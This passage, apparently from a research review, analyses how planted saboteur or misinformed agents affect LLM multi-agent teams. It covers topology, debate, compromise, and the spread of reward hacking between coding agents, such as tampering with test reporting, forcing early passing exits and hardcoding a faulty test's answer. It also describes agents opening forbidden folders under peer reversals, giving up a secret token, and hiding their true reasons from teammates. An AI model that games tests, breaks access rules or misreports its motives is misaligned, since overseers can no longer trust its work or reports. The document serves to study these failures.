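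A 5-point drop in the programming score is also not equivalent to a 5-point drop in the translation score, because the scales differ. The programming score is the share of problems solved, while the translation score comes from BLEURT-20, an automatic measure of how well a translation matches a reference.

In most of these experiments, the planted agent did the work and others checked it. Huang and colleagues also planted faults in the agents that assign work, which lowered programming scores more than faults in the agents that carry it out. In Camel, the score was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty user, the agent that gives the instructions. In MetaGPT, it was 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The researchers say this is because an agent whose job is to follow instructions has trouble recognising bad ones.

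These gaps amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164. The comparison may also mix two methods. The paper describes rewriting the roles of all four agents, but its scores for the assistant and the coder match those it reports elsewhere for corrupted messages.

A test with two faulty agents gives clearer evidence about roles. On 50 arithmetic questions, an AgentVerse team with a saboteur as its solver scored 16.0%. Adding a second saboteur as critic lowered the score to 14.0%, or one fewer right answer, while adding one as planner lowered it to 2.0%, or seven fewer. When the researchers corrupted messages instead, the team scored 14.0% with the critic as the second faulty agent and 12.0% with the planner, a difference of one question.

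### Changing only the links

A fair test of topology would keep the following the same in every team:

- the number of agents, their models and their instructions;
- the tools, and the information each agent starts with;
- the planted fault, and how often it occurs;
- the rule for reaching a final answer;
- the total number of messages or words.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that changing a team's topology also changes how much its agents communicate, unless researchers fix a communication budget. If each of six agents sends one message to every agent it is linked to, a flat team exchanges 30 messages and a star exchanges 10. The flat team has more opportunities to spread the fault and to correct it.

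The planted agent's position needs the same care. Researchers can plant the fault in each position in turn or choose one at random, as *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) does. In its game, players do best if they all choose the risky option, but the planted players announce that option and then choose the safe one. The study separately compares three topologies, running each 20 times. Players see everyone's messages, only their two neighbours' messages, or mainly those of one central player. With so few runs, two success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

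Such tests are hard to set up because, as Yang and colleagues note, changing a team's architecture often changes its topology, shared memory, authority and oversight together. They recommend isolating one of these where possible and reporting the rest. They also suggest removing the interaction between agents to see whether the harm persists, since a weakness that a single agent already has is little evidence about the team.

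Huang and colleagues made one comparison of this sort, between a star with a leader and three workers and a flat team of four, both using GPT-3.5 on the 50 arithmetic questions. The star's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 30.0% with a rewritten role and to 28.0% with corrupted messages, a loss of three or four questions. The flat team's fell from 28.0% to 20.0% and 16.0%, a loss of four or six. This agrees with the main result, but the margin is only one or two questions, and the star was already ahead in the clean runs. Huang and colleagues also don't specify which of the four agents was faulty, which matters a great deal in a star.

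A much larger experiment produced a different ranking of the structures. Zhou and colleagues compared three structures on 100 web browsing, programming and office tasks, using three recent models and matched runs. Under communication faults, the flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential team 3.3% and the hierarchical team 3.2%.

The reason is how the flat team is built. The sequential team is a chain in which a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the decision. The flat team is the same chain with one extra link, which carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. When a fault erased the message from worker to verifier, the extra link raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the fault occurred earlier, before the worker had any evidence to send, the extra link changed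 the success rate by less than 1 point.

Knowing that a team is flat is therefore less informative than knowing which route the evidence takes. A second route protects the team only if it doesn't carry the same bad information as the first. In one set of 18 runs, the flat team succeeded every time the fault hit only the main route and failed every time it hit all the routes.

Zhou and colleagues damaged messages in transit, so the extra link always carried the honest worker's original evidence. A worker that was itself a saboteur could send the same false evidence by both routes, which limits what we can learn about planted agents from this experiment. The success rates of about 3% partly reflect strict scoring, since some tasks required the right supporting evidence to arrive as well as the right answer.

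A chain of agents can recover without a second route if it can consult the source again. On one group of administrative tasks, sequential and hierarchical teams using one of the models lost the result of a web lookup in 110 runs. In 82 of those runs, the worker later received another table from the website, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

The extra link also changed the mix of failures. Silent failures, in which the work carries on with no immediate sign of trouble, occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. But the flat team had far fewer failures overall, so silent ones made up 51.6% of its failures, compared with 18.6% in the sequential team. An observer that relies on missing messages and timeouts would have fewer signals to work with in the flat team, even though that team is more robust.

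In the runs common to all teams and models, switching to the flat topology rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. The effect of topology can also depend on the model, so a ranking of topologies established with one model may not hold for another. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) kept roles and private memory fixed and gave teams harmful requests, without a planted agent. On its measure of harm, a star was the riskiest topology for Qwen3-VL, at 37%, compared with 20–21% for a chain and a fully connected team. For Llama 70B, the fully connected team was the riskiest, at 36%. GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% with every topology, which left little harm for a change of topology to reduce.

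*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared ring, flat, random and other graphs and found that unsupported claims spread less through sparse, local links than through denser connections, which gave them more routes. Sparse links also limit the exchange of useful information, so a team that keeps a fault from spreading may be slower to share a correction.

### A misinformed or persuasive debater

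Debate lets a team compare several answers, which should help it discard a wrong one. But the debaters read each other's arguments, so their answers are no longer independent.

Becker and colleagues separated these two effects in debates among three honest agents, some of whom had read a false passage. They compared each debate with a silent vote, in which the same model answered the question three times independently. They showed the model the passage for as many of these answers as there were misinformed debaters.

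With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models when the debaters decided by voting. The debates had looked robust because two of the three agents had not seen the misleading passage and could outvote the one that had, which Becker and colleagues call dilution. In the debate, the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the other two, which it could not do in the silent vote.

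The misinformed agent changed more minds than an uninformed agent did because it disagreed more often. After the first turn, it disagreed with a given teammate 50–93% of the time, compared with 7–39% for an uninformed agent. Once a disagreement arose, teammates were no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than an uninformed dissenter's.

Speaking order also mattered. The agents always spoke in the same order, and under the consensus rule the last speaker's final answer became the team's answer. The misinformed agent's answer prevailed in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. A team in which every agent hears all the others can therefore still behave like a chain if one agent has the final word. Voting avoided this and was 6 to 13 points more accurate than consensus on moral questions when one agent was misinformed.

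When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate beat the silent vote by up to 24 points under voting and up to 29 under consensus, mainly with two of the three models. Debate can therefore help when most agents are misinformed, even though it adds nothing when most are already correct.

Becker and colleagues also added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy. They attribute this to timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions. By contrast, the inspector that Huang and colleagues added to their coding team corrected messages before they reached the next agent, and it recovered most of the lost score.

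An agent that tries to persuade can do more damage than an honest but misinformed one. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, planted a single adversary that argued coherently and confidently for wrong answers. The adversary lowered the team's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Generating several arguments and keeping the best, or retrieving documents to support a claim, could make the attack stronger. Both techniques normally improve a model's output, but here they made flawed arguments look more credible.

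Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help. Mathematically, more honest agents should protect a team that decides by majority vote, but only if they keep their own judgement. If the same argument convinces them all, their votes are no longer separate evidence. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in Camel, where conversations with planted errors averaged 8.9 rounds when they produced correct code and 11.6 when they failed, so the agents spent longer on the hard cases without solving them.

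### Teams that compromise

Some teams resist a saboteur because no member has much influence. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. The agents had no assigned roles, discussed the ranking openly for four rounds and then voted. In one experiment, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's performance hardly suffered, whatever its size or its mix of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

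In other runs, one member had the expert's information, but the team used it poorly. Even when the researchers told everyone who the expert was, the team's ranking had 82% more error than the expert's on the Moon task and 59% more on the sea task. Teams of eight fell further behind the expert than teams of two or four.

Transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because the other agents often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and their own instead of deferring. The more they did this, the further the team fell short, with a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on a task about choosing a student president. On the sea task, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant.

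Suppose three agents rank an item 5th and the fourth ranks it 15th. If the team averages the rankings, the item lands at 7.5, a quarter of the way towards the fourth agent's ranking. The result is the same whether the fourth agent is a saboteur or the only one who knows the answer.

Pappu and colleagues offer this dilution as a hypothesis about the saboteur and did not test it by varying how willing teams were to compromise. The task may also explain why their saboteur did so little harm while the persuasive debater did so much, because a team can settle on a middle position in a ranking but not on a question with two possible answers. An agent given a bad ranking and told to sabotage may also argue less well than one designed to persuade.

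The same study tested teams of stronger models on standard question sets and reports that they fell short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. Here "expert" means an ideal choice of the best agent for each question, which no single model could match. On the hardest set, the team scored 28%, just below the best single model's 29% but far below the ideal choice's 47.5%.

Agreement doesn't always protect a team, either. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (2025) reports that simulated teams coped better with adversarial disruption when their members kept moderately diverse views. The simulations covered disaster response, misinformation containment and contributions to public goods. Compromise may dilute one bad opinion, but if everyone converges too early, nobody is left to object when the shared view is wrong.

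Researchers could check for this by pairing each run that has a saboteur with one in which the only agent that disagrees with the rest is right. If the team ignores the lone agent in both runs, it has not recognised the sabotage, and it would ignore a correct warning too.

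## When other agents copy the planted agent

Teammates can copy a planted agent's bad behaviour, as well as pass on or repair its bad work. Suppose a planted coder rigs its program to pass a test without solving the problem. A tester that delivers this program is passing on bad work, but a second coder that reads it and then rigs its own program for a different task has copied the behaviour. If the researchers remove the planted agent and its program, the tester has no bad work left to deliver, but the second coder can keep cheating.

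Copying also changes what a monitor has to find. Suppose a team of ten has one planted agent, three teammates copy it, and a monitor flags all four. If the researchers count only the planted agent as a cheater, three of the four alerts are false alarms and precision is 25%. If they count every agent that cheated, precision is 100%, and the base rate of cheating has risen from 10% to 40%. Researchers therefore need to record what every agent did, as well as which one they corrupted.

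### Cheating on a different task

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. To isolate adoption of the strategy, they never showed an agent the planted agent's answer to a problem the agent itself had to solve. The planted agents were two small models that had learned to cheat while training on programming problems. One tampered with how the testing software reported results, and the other made the tests stop early and signal success.

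A new coder read 3, 5 or 10 of the planted agent's programs, all written for other problems and all with passing results, and then wrote its own. Hu and colleagues counted the new program as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that the trick couldn't fool. These are some of the rates after ten programs:

| Model that read the programs | Copied the reporting trick | Copied the early stop |
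|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A low cheating rate can mean that a model won't cheat or that it can't work out how to. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 is a strong model, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain its low rate. But a study that looks only at first attempts would miss the cheating that came later. When GPT-5.5's first program failed and it received the error report, it went on to cheat in 14.5% of cases after reading three programs with the reporting trick, and in 24.9% after reading ten.

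The researchers also built chains in which each coder read the previous coder's passing programs, so that only the first coder ever saw the planted agent's work. Whether cheating grows or dies out along such a chain depends, in their analysis, on a propagation factor:

R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of programs each coder reads, θ is the chance that it cheats after reading exactly one cheat, and u is its chance of solving the problem when it reads no cheats. As long as cheats are rare, they become more common if R is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. Suppose k is 5 and θ is 0.1. On easy problems with u = 0.8, R is about 0.6, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. On hard problems with u = 0.2, R is 2.5.

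The chains mostly fit this pattern. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions reduced the share of cheats, but on hard problems several models kept cheating after the planted agent was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early stop became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. Removing the planted agent from such a team would not stop the cheating.

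The formula assumes that nobody cheats without having seen a cheat, and this assumption doesn't always hold.

### A test that no honest program can pass

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used released models without training any of them to cheat. The November 2026 preprint covers 17 preregistered experiments, for which Vaid fixed the design, analysis and predictions in advance. They involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in every round it played. Of those 20,111, 16,129 were GPT-5.6-luna, so the study covers a wider range of conditions than of models.

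Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write special cases for their inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. In most experiments, software flagged suspect programs, and a language model that was not told the experimental condition confirmed which ones cheated.

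When GPT-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that worked for three rounds and shared a file of everyone's previous submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among lone agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

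Once an accepted cheat was in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from the live teams, where Vaid did not decide who would see a cheat. Some problems probably tempt agents more than others, and a problem that produced cheats in the first round would have produced more in the second even without copying. So the 90-point gap probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat.

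A fairer estimate comes from an experiment in which Vaid planted the entries in the file and varied only how many of them were accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single cheat still has a very large effect, between 41 and 77 points, but for GPT-5.6-luna the effect is closer to 50 points than to 90.

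The behaviour also carried over to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect. In Hu and colleagues' chains, by contrast, new coders read the actual programs, and cheating could survive replacement.

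### Accepted, rejected and reversed

Vaid tested the effect of labels by showing agents the same cheat marked in a file as accepted, marked as rejected, or left unlabelled. Agents copied it far more often when it was marked as accepted than in the other two cases. In one experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did after Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

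Other edits helped only partly. Cheating by GPT-4.1 agents fell from 86% to 80% when they were told that the file was just for information. A note stating that the test was faulty worked better, roughly halving cheating by GPT-4.1 (86% to 44%) and GPT-5.6-terra (61% to 32%), but GPT-5.6-luna's rate fell only from 95% to 81%.

An automatic check that accepts anything with a passing score is easy to fool, so Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw one (34%) cheated as well. The reviewer's recall was over 99%, but recall doesn't measure whether cheating spreads to other workers.

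The number of those 59 who copied is less certain, because the experiment had no comparison group of workers who saw no cheat. Elsewhere in the study, the share of GPT-5.6-luna agents that cheated without seeing a cheat first ranged from 0% to 44%, and much of that variation came from what their instructions said about acceptance.

### Warnings from honest agents

Vaid also had honest agents post a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. With one unlabelled cheat among six entries in the file, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. A message from the cheater recommending its approach made no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without it).

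The same warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat: 82% of agents still cheated after reading it, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The warning's location also mattered. In an experiment with an accepted cheat, an honest agent's note in the file explaining why it had stopped work barely reduced copying, from 81 of 84 agents to 78. Vaid suggests that the warning's timing helps explain a Google DeepMind study of spontaneous cheating, in which agents reported a cheat to the group but could not stop it from spreading.

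### One cheater among 256 agents

The largest experiment put one planted cheater in each network of 256 agents. Another 64 planted agents always submitted correct code, which failed the faulty test. The remaining 191 agents were live. They worked on one problem over several rounds, and each saw the previous submissions of six neighbours, without labels.

On the first of two problems, 11% of live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When the 64 honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated after three rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time when they had at least one cheating neighbour and 2% of the time otherwise.

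Most of the cheating in the first round must have had a source other than the planted cheater. Only six agents in each network, about 3% of the live agents, could see the planted cheat in that round, yet 11% cheated. The results therefore don't show that one cheater corrupted a third of an organisation. The honest agents may have been another source. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none in teams of the same size with an empty file. Vaid ran no network without a planted cheater, so we don't know how much cheating would have arisen anyway.

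The result also depends on the problem. On the second one, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though a planted agent was cheating there too.

Vaid also compared two patterns of links. In clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. In random networks they seldom were, so cheating could spread to new parts of the network sooner. As one would expect, cheating reached more agents in the random networks (34%) than in the clustered ones (26%). But the published counts imply that each figure comes from only two networks. Agents in the same network influence each other, so the 382 agents behind each percentage aren't 382 independent tests. Even if both random networks had more cheating than both clustered ones, that would happen by chance one time in six if the pattern of links made no difference. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to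 detect such a difference.

### Models that did not copy

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it had noticed the opportunity. All the OpenAI models Vaid tested copied the cheating.

This doesn't show that copying is a trait of one company's models, because Hu and colleagues found the reverse. In their study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the reporting trick in up to 85% of programs and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Newer Claude models copied less, but Hu and colleagues used different problems and tricks and did not test Opus 5.5. A result for one model and one trick is weak evidence about another combination.

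### A teammate who admits to cheating

Vaid's agents could see a working cheat for their own problem. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) removed that possibility by giving every agent in a team a different task. Their question came from criminology. People whose friends break the law are more likely to break it themselves, but people also choose their friends, so it is hard to tell influence from selection. AI agents can't choose their teammates, and the researchers assigned teammates at random.

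They ran 420 teams, each with three agents on the same model and a scripted fourth member. As in Vaid's experiments, one test in each task contradicted the instructions. Once every agent had run its tests, the scripted member either said that it had written the expected answer into its code and that "everyone does it", said that it had left the test failing and explained why, or stayed silent.

| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate |
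|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

The overall rise of 3.3 points looks small compared with Vaid's results, partly because four of the seven models had cheating rates that could hardly change or didn't change. The other three cheated 80% of the time with a silent teammate, 88% with a cheating one and 64% with an honest one. Most of these differences came from DeepSeek, which accounted for 12 of the net 14 extra cheats after the confession and 20 of the 30 fewer after the honest message.

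Timing explains part of the difference between models. By the time the scripted member sent its message, 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written the wrong answer into their code, and none of them opened the message. Their 100% rate therefore doesn't measure how they respond to a cheating teammate. DeepSeek and Qwen agents usually tried an honest solution first, so the message reached them while they were still deciding. The high rates with a silent teammate may also be partly due to the instructions, which told every agent that the task counts as accepted when all the tests pass. Vaid found that a similar sentence was enough to start the cheating.

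Agents copied the planted agent's excuse as well as its cheating. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal or standard practice when the teammate had confessed, compared with 3.4% when the teammate stayed silent. Several described it as the team's norm, although they had heard from only one member. The judges who coded these statements agreed only moderately after correction for chance, but a human coder who checked a sample found an even wider gap.

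The Claude agents read the confession in more than 90% of cases and told the user about it in most of their final reports. No other model did so in more than 20%.

### Arguments and reversals

The security company Check Point scripted ten teammates at once, in a test that its research engineer Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. The agent under test worked in a finance team and needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. The honest response was to report that it was stuck. Check Point adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule in roughly half of all runs, which left room for that rate to rise or fall.

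When teammates argued for opening the folder, the agent opened it less often. The rate fell from 33% to 11% when they insisted that someone had lifted the restriction and that several of them had already read the file. It fell to 9% when they compared costs and benefits, and to 17% when one of them asked the agent to return a favour.

The effect was the opposite when teammates first promised to obey the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file, without giving a reason or asking the agent to follow. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs with no reversals, 74% with four, and 98% with eight.

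Laurmaa suggests that to an agent, a reversal looks like a sign of new information, while an argument is easy to recognise as pressure. The scenario supports this reading because it also included an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. When the agent gave a reason for breaking the rule, it cited that message. In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, it never mentioned its teammates, and about 90% of the time it gave no reason. An investigator who read only this agent's log would not learn that anyone had influenced it. Ozer and colleagues' agents, though, sometimes named the teammate they were following.

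The study comes from a company that sells controls for AI agents, and it tested one unnamed model in one scenario, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Direct requests also don't always backfire, and an agent may be more easily persuaded by an offer of help than by an argument. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports an experiment by the research company AE Studio in which agents in a forum had the solution to a coding agent's task and demanded a secret token in return. The coding agents gave up the token in 15% of runs, compared with 2% on ordinary forums.

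### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. The agents may infer from the shared file that the team tolerates cheating, or they may simply learn from it how to pass a test that every honest program fails.

The label experiments support permission as the explanation, because only the verdict on the code changed, not the code itself. The sentence about acceptance also supports it, because it raised cheating among lone agents, who had no cheat to copy. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the pattern of activity that appears when someone tells it that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so this adds little to the behavioural results.

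Permission fits best as an explanation when the copying agent already knows how to do what it copies. Check Point's agent, for example, already knew how to open a folder. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* describes a similar case from a study with no planted agent, in which pairs of agents could earn points by approving each other's work without the evidence that the rules required. GPT-5.6-luna, the model behind most of Vaid's results, typically broke the rule after its partner had done so and been rewarded. The model didn't need to learn how to approve a report, so its partner can only have shown that breaking the rule earned a reward.

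Most agents copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the file, which permission can't explain. A snippet of cheating code with no author or label raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no further difference. The form of the code seems to matter too, since 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that came from the experimenters.

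Hu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Both of their planted agents showed only programs that had passed, so both behaviors seemed equally approved, but Claude Opus 4.7 copied the reporting trick more than four times as often as the early stop. The researchers think this is because the reporting trick looks like ordinary testing code that a programmer might reuse, while the early stop has no obvious connection with the problem.

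Both explanations can be true. Agents seem to copy a visible method to some extent whatever the verdict on it, and they copy it much more when it is approved. Ozer and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two effects, because the scripted teammate named its technique and called it normal in the same message.

The remedy depends on why agents copy the cheat. If they mainly need permission, an honest verdict should stop most of the copying. If they mainly need a method, a rejected cheat remains dangerous while other agents can read it, so the team would have to delete it. Vaid proposes deletion as a future experiment but has not tested it.

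## Whether teammates notice and what they do about it

Copying is only one possible response to a planted agent. Teammates can also object to what it does, or make up for the damage. Suppose four cooks work together and the soup is late. The other three may go through four steps:

1. They notice trouble: no soup has gone out for a while.
2. They name the agent: the problem is Player 2.
3. They diagnose the fault: the chopped tomatoes are on a table at the far end of the kitchen.
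4. They recover: someone fetches the tomatoes, and the soup goes out.

A team can skip steps. A "detection rate" can refer to any of the first three steps, so two studies with similar rates may have measured different things.

### Three versions of a bad cook

Heo and colleagues based their kitchen experiment on the cooperative video game Overcooked. Player 1 brings onions, Player 2 brings tomatoes, Player 3 chops them, and Player 4 cooks and serves. All four run on GPT-5.4 mini. Player 2 is either honest or one of three kinds of planted agent, and each kind leaves different evidence.

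| Version of Player 2 | What it does | What a teammate has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Reneger | Agrees to one job in the chat and does another | Its words and its next action |
| Misallocator | Does its own job but also takes over parts of other cooks' jobs | What each cook is doing and what each agreed to do |
| Disruptor | Leaves half-prepared ingredients on out-of-the-way tables | The team's progress over many steps |

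The researchers tested the four versions of Player 2 in three kitchen layouts and at two levels of vigilance. They ran each of the 24 combinations 30 times, for a total of 720 episodes. At the lower level, they instructed the other cooks to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant player to deal with them. At the higher level, they also instructed the cooks to name whoever was responsible.

At the lower level, teams with an honest Player 2 served an average of 7.4 soups, compared with 6.3 for teams with a Misallocator, 6.0 for teams with a Reneger and 4.7 for teams with a Disruptor. The Disruptor caused a statistically clear loss in all three kitchens. The Reneger caused one only in the kitchen where the cooks pass ingredients around a ring, and the Misallocator didn't cause one in any kitchen.

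The cooks also took longest to notice the Disruptor. On average, they first mentioned a problem at about action 77 of a possible 250, compared with action 47 for the Reneger and 42 for the Misallocator. The Disruptor was still noticed last when the researchers replaced GPT-5.4 mini with a Google model or an Alibaba model. Cooks often put ingredients on tables for each other, so each of the Disruptor's moves looks normal by itself, and the pattern becomes clear only after several ingredients have been misplaced.

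A pilot suggests that the culprit's place in the line also affects how soon teammates name it. They first named the Disruptor at around action 75 when it was one of the two cooks who deliver ingredients, but at action 138 when it was Player 3 and action 118 when it was Player 4. Heo and colleagues think teammates first blamed the cooks earlier in the line, whose deliveries seemed to be missing. The pilot had only 15 episodes for each position, so the exact delays are uncertain.

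### Naming Player 2 without finding the fault

Two annotators read the chat from the episodes with a planted agent. They recorded whether any message named Player 2, whether the same message also described what was wrong, and whether it then gave an instruction.

| Version of Player 2 | Named | Named and diagnosed | Named, diagnosed and instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% | 61% | 12% |
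| Misallocator | 88% | 54% | 20% |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% | 13% |

Teammates named the Disruptor most often but diagnosed the problem least often. In 64 of its 90 episodes, they repeated a request at least twice without adding new information, typically asking Player 2 to bring the tomatoes. When they described a problem, they mentioned the symptom, such as a missing ingredient, but not its cause several steps earlier.

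The Reneger was easier to diagnose because teammates could read its promise in the chat and see in the kitchen that it hadn't followed through. With the Misallocator, teammates at first adjusted their own roles or spread the blame across the team. Player 2 encouraged this by claiming that the extra work was its job or that it was only helping. The cooks began to identify Player 2 more specifically after it had intruded several times.

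The experiment's design helped produce the high naming rates. A simple program determined when the cooks raised problems, calling on one to speak when it detected signs such as a stalled pot or a player stuck in one place. The program gave no reason, so the cook still had to work out what was wrong, but the cook's instructions required it to say something and to address one specific player by name. Even at the lower level of vigilance, the instructions also suggested checking whether players' words matched their actions and whether anyone was doing another player's job.

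Some of the 88–97% may be ordinary requests for tomatoes. Player 2 supplied the tomatoes, so a cook without any would call on Player 2 whether or not it suspected anything. The annotators counted a message as naming Player 2 if it directed the repair at Player 2, and a plain request for tomatoes could meet that test. They coded no episodes with an honest Player 2, so the 88–97% is a kind of recall without a corresponding false-positive rate.

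An honest Player 2 also made mistakes that looked like sabotage, breaking the rules in 6.5% of the relevant steps, compared with about 30% for the planted versions. A teammate therefore can't tell from one misplaced tomato which version it is working with.

### Working around a teammate that cannot change

No complaint could change what Player 2 did, so recovery here means the other three reorganised their own work. The experiment can't show whether teammates would have talked a more responsive agent out of its behaviour, or how often a merely careless agent would have corrected itself once someone pointed out the mistake.

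Teams recovered best from the Reneger, serving soup at a clearly higher rate after they noticed trouble. The gain was smaller and less certain with the Misallocator, and with the Disruptor the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. In 48.3% of the corrective messages about the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plan without telling Player 2 what to do. For example, a cook might say that the tomatoes were already in the pot and that it would serve the soup itself. Such a message corrects what the team believes about the kitchen and gets the soup served, even though Player 2 carries on as before.

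Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when a single message includes both the faulty agent's name and a diagnosis of the fault. They argue that a kitchen leaves no time for follow-up questions, because every extra message takes time away from cooking. A team that takes turns could name an agent in one message and work out the fault in the next.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes mainly from comparing three kinds of planted agent, which differ in many other ways. Comparing episodes with the same kind of planted agent is a better test. The published averages imply that teams facing a Reneger served about 1.5 more soups when a message both named and diagnosed it than when messages only named it. The difference was about 0.5 soups for the Misallocator and 0.4 for the Disruptor. Even these differences don't show that diagnosis caused the recovery,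 because a cook may find it easier to see what has gone wrong in a kitchen that is already running well.

The coding rule may also have excluded some diagnoses. A cook that described the problem in one message and named Player 2 in the next got no credit for combining them. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate how well teams handled the Disruptor, whose effects took longer to piece together.

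### What teammates know but do not say

In the experiment, a fault counts as noticed only when someone writes about it, though a cook that silently avoids Player 2 may also have noticed.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) had no planted agent, but its agents often withheld or disguised what they knew about a colleague. Personal agents divided work among four employees in a simulated company chat. Private messages told two of the agents that their employees refused to work with a colleague called Bob after repeated harassment, and another agent kept asking for reasons. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents who had been told revealed that Bob was the reason. A general instruction to keep private matters private reduced this to 29%, and a strict one reduced it to 1%.

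Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 misrepresented their reasons. They made false claims, for example about who was best suited to a task, or presented a true but secondary consideration as their motive. An observer who read only the public chat would have concluded that these agents had no complaint about Bob.

The agents in *Trilemma* learned about Bob from private messages, so the study doesn't measure how often teammates notice a saboteur on their own. But it shows that an agent's silence is poor evidence of ignorance. Researchers who want to measure noticing could also ask each teammate privately, after the run, whether anything had seemed wrong and who was responsible. They would need to ask the same questions after clean runs, because the questions may prompt an accusation.

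### The cost of vigilance

Heo and colleagues tested whether teams diagnose a Disruptor better when told to look harder for the culprit. Their higher level of vigilance required a cook to name the responsible player, describe the bottleneck and give an instruction, all in one message.

| Version of Player 2 | Soups, lower vigilance | Soups, higher vigilance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
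| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 | −0.2 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
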